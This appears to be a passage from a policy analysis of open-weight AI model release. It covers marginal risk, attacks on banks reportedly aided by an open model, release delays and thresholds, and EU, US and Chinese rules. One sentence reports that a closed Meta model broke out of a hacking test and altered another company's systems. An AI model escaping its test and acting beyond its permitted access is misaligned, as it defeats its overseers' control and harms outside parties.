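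That report, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published in November with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, presents such use as a new form of dependence. It compares Chinese models with Huawei's network equipment, which was cheap to adopt but led Congress to fund a $5 billion removal programme. The committees argue that Chinese developers are operating at a loss with state support and could later tighten their licences. Beijing has also reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models.

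The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company can keep using weights it has already downloaded even if Beijing cuts off later versions, and it can inspect the model's behaviour before relying on it. But the committees warn that ordinary tests may miss some security problems, and that replacing a model can take months. *Responsibility follows control* argues instead that independence depends on who controls software, not on where it comes from. This is a good argument for running a model privately, but it doesn't help a company that needs a better model next year and can get one from only one country.

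Finally, the signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 after the company was hacked supports this. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web reports that Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

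### The case against release

Even Microsoft and the letter's other signatories accept that nobody can control weights after release and that modified copies are hard to trace. Amodei emphasises that developers can't monitor how people use released models. But he calls open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposes banning open models as a category. He worries most that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models for its military and police, which he notes it could do without publishing anything.

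Amodei thinks the attacker's advantage could be especially large in biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. He argues that testing should determine whether this worry is justified, but the evidence so far is insufficient because public tests of open models provide little information about practical laboratory work. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells closed models and would benefit from restrictions on open ones, but SaferAI reaches a similar conclusion without that interest.

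In late September and early October, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that the attacker used an open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, open models have contributed to serious break-ins as well as to the simpler malware of 2025. To estimate the marginal risk, investigators would still need to find out whether the attacker could have done the same with a closed model or older tools.

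Uren replies that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle", partly because criminal hacking and legitimate security work look the same to anyone who doesn't know the user's intent. He wants governments to concentrate on improving security instead. In the clinic example, preparation cuts the harm from the release by four fifths. But preparation takes time, so its value is also a reason to slow down the most dangerous releases.

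MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, responds to others' argument that reviewing open models before release is pointless because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. He replies that people can remove some closed models' safeguards too, and that this is no reason to exempt those models from review. His reply is right about ordinary users, who mostly run a model as they find it, but weaker for determined attackers. A review meant to stop them would have to test what the model can do once the safeguards are gone.

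MacCarthy opposes banning all open models but would ban those that fail a safety review. He argues that such a ban is enforceable because most people get weights from Hugging Face or use them through large cloud companies, which US law can reach. This argument is good for the largest models, because few criminals own the chips to run them, although foreign cloud companies could still host these models. It works less well for models that fit on one computer, since people can share those files directly.

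### Many small releases, and one country's restraint

A series of releases can add a lot of risk even if each adds little. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the success rate of attacks on unprepared clinics by 1.5 percentage points, from 5% at the start to 20% at the end. Each developer compares its model with the previous one, finds that it adds only 15 break-ins a year, and releases the weights, although together the ten models add 150. Wallace and colleagues raised this problem when they tested gpt-oss.

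The objection is sound, but it applies more to a moving baseline than to marginal risk itself. Kapoor and colleagues allow for baselines other than the present, so developers could compare every new model with the tools available on a fixed date. The tenth developer would then see that the total number of break-ins had risen by 150. The developer still couldn't decide what to do from that total alone, because cancelling the tenth release would prevent only 15 of those break-ins.

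The usual reply is that restraint by one developer or country changes little if others publish anyway. The strength of this argument depends on how soon they publish. If a developer withholds a model that would add 150 break-ins a year and a rival publishes an equally capable one three months later, the delay prevents about 38 break-ins. If the rival publishes after only a week, the delay prevents about three. The leading open-weight releases between June and November 2026 came one to three months apart, so a single developer could usually delay the harm only briefly.

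This is a strong argument against restricting only American open models, because the best open models are Chinese and would remain available. It is much weaker against an agreement that includes China, because a handful of companies under one government publish most of the leading open models. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest. MacCarthy would make safety testing a condition of selling or offering any model in the United States, partly to give China a reason to cooperate. The American and Chinese governments agreed to begin discussions on AI after Xi Jinping's visit to the United States, according to China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026).

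### Options between open and closed

A developer can delay publishing a model's weights and first offer the model through its own service. In the clinic example, waiting until the clinics have prepared would reduce the added break-ins from 150 a year to 30. The delay is a fairly minor inconvenience for legitimate users, but it achieves nothing if the clinics don't use the time to prepare or a competitor publishes first.

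**Access for vetted users.** A developer can let approved researchers and defenders use a model with fewer restrictions, as Anthropic does with Mythos. The developer can still monitor these users and withdraw access, but they don't get the privacy or independence of running the model themselves. Giving them the weights would solve this, but one leak could make the model public. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model in 2023 as evidence that limits on who gets the weights are hard to enforce. Özcan, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, suggests restricted medical databases as a precedent but accepts that AI would need a new design.

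A government or developer can set a capability threshold, allowing most models to be open and applying extra rules only to those above some level of danger. Amodei supports mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with no burden on weaker ones from startups and universities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on assessed risk, but finds no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release a model.

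The difficulty is choosing what to measure. Training compute is easy to count but a poor guide to ability. Tests of hacking or biology skills measure the danger more directly but cost more. The threshold should also be fixed, or at least change only when defences change. Moonshot's rule for hacking ability doesn't do this, because its threshold moves with the abilities of the leading closed models.

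A company can publish a small model and keep its largest one closed. A small model can do many routine jobs and is easier to run privately, but defenders who need a strong model to analyse an attack would have to rent one. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data could let developers publish larger models, if it works as well in them as it has in small ones.

Thresholds and delays complement each other. A threshold can identify the few models that justify a delay, and the delay gives defenders time to respond to the test results. Neither requires a decision about open models in general.

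### The rules in December 2026

Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) notes that many AI rules don't distinguish between open and closed models, but the European Union's AI Act does. The Act normally requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for the authorities and to give information to companies that build on the model. The European Commission's *Article 53* makes an exception for models whose weights, architecture and usage information are public and whose licence lets people use, modify and distribute them. Their developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Kimi K3 may not qualify for this exception, because its licence requires some large companies to negotiate a separate agreement.

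The exception also doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's *Recital 104* says that an open licence isn't enough to excuse such models. Their developers must test them, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents, though incidents on other people's machines may be hard to report. DeepSeek-R1, at an estimated 4 × 10²⁴ operations, falls below the threshold. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 104 billion active parameters, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, passes it after about 16 trillion training tokens. That is only slightly more than DeepSeek used for V3, so the presumption very probably covers Kimi. The leading open models therefore get little relief from the Act.

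In the United States, President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June setting up a voluntary review for advanced models. Under the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides how much hacking ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order doesn't mention open weights, and it says that nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

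The White House decided not to publish the resulting framework (Forlini, 2026), but sources told Axios that it defines covered models as only closed-source ones (*Scoop*, 2026). Officials said in August that they were considering adding open models (Mitchell, *SCOOP*, 2026). If the reported definition still stands, a developer could put a closed model through the review and avoid it for the next version by publishing the weights. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta, which planned to publish Muse Spark 1.2 after its closed predecessor broke out of a hacking test and altered another company's systems. Including open models would bring in American developers such as Meta, but a voluntary review would do little about Moonshot or Z.ai. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer as saying it was "never going to be the right tool" for Kimi K3 or Qwen.

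The United States has not banned Chinese open models. In July, officials were considering procurement limits, security warnings and other ways to discourage their use, according to *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). Lawfare reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". By mid-October, the government had put no Chinese developer on the Commerce Department's Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

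Such a listing might change less than its supporters expect. Z.ai is already on the Entity List, yet Hugging Face and even CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, have run its GLM-5.2 model. The list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company, and downloading published weights doesn't supply the company with anything.

Congress has focused on alternatives to a ban. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a September bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The House committees' November report recommends building an American alternative, finding out where Chinese models are used, sharing information about threats and penalising illicit distillation.

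China proposed its own export controls on 16 October. The draft would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control list, including 23 in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of AI agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Companies could still export restricted technologies if they followed the rules. The ministries behind the draft took comments until 15 November, but exporters have had to register some transfers in advance since the day it came out, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

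China's draft rules distinguish between transferring a technology and giving people access to a service, and leave some digital services outside the controls on large models, EconoTimes reports. Publishing weights looks more like a transfer, because users get the model itself. China couldn't recall Kimi and GLM weights that people already have, but a developer might need a licence to publish a new model that uses a restricted technology. China plans to streamline licensing, according to China Money Network, but it could still use it to delay or stop a release. That would affect the supply of leading open models far more than anything the United States has adopted.
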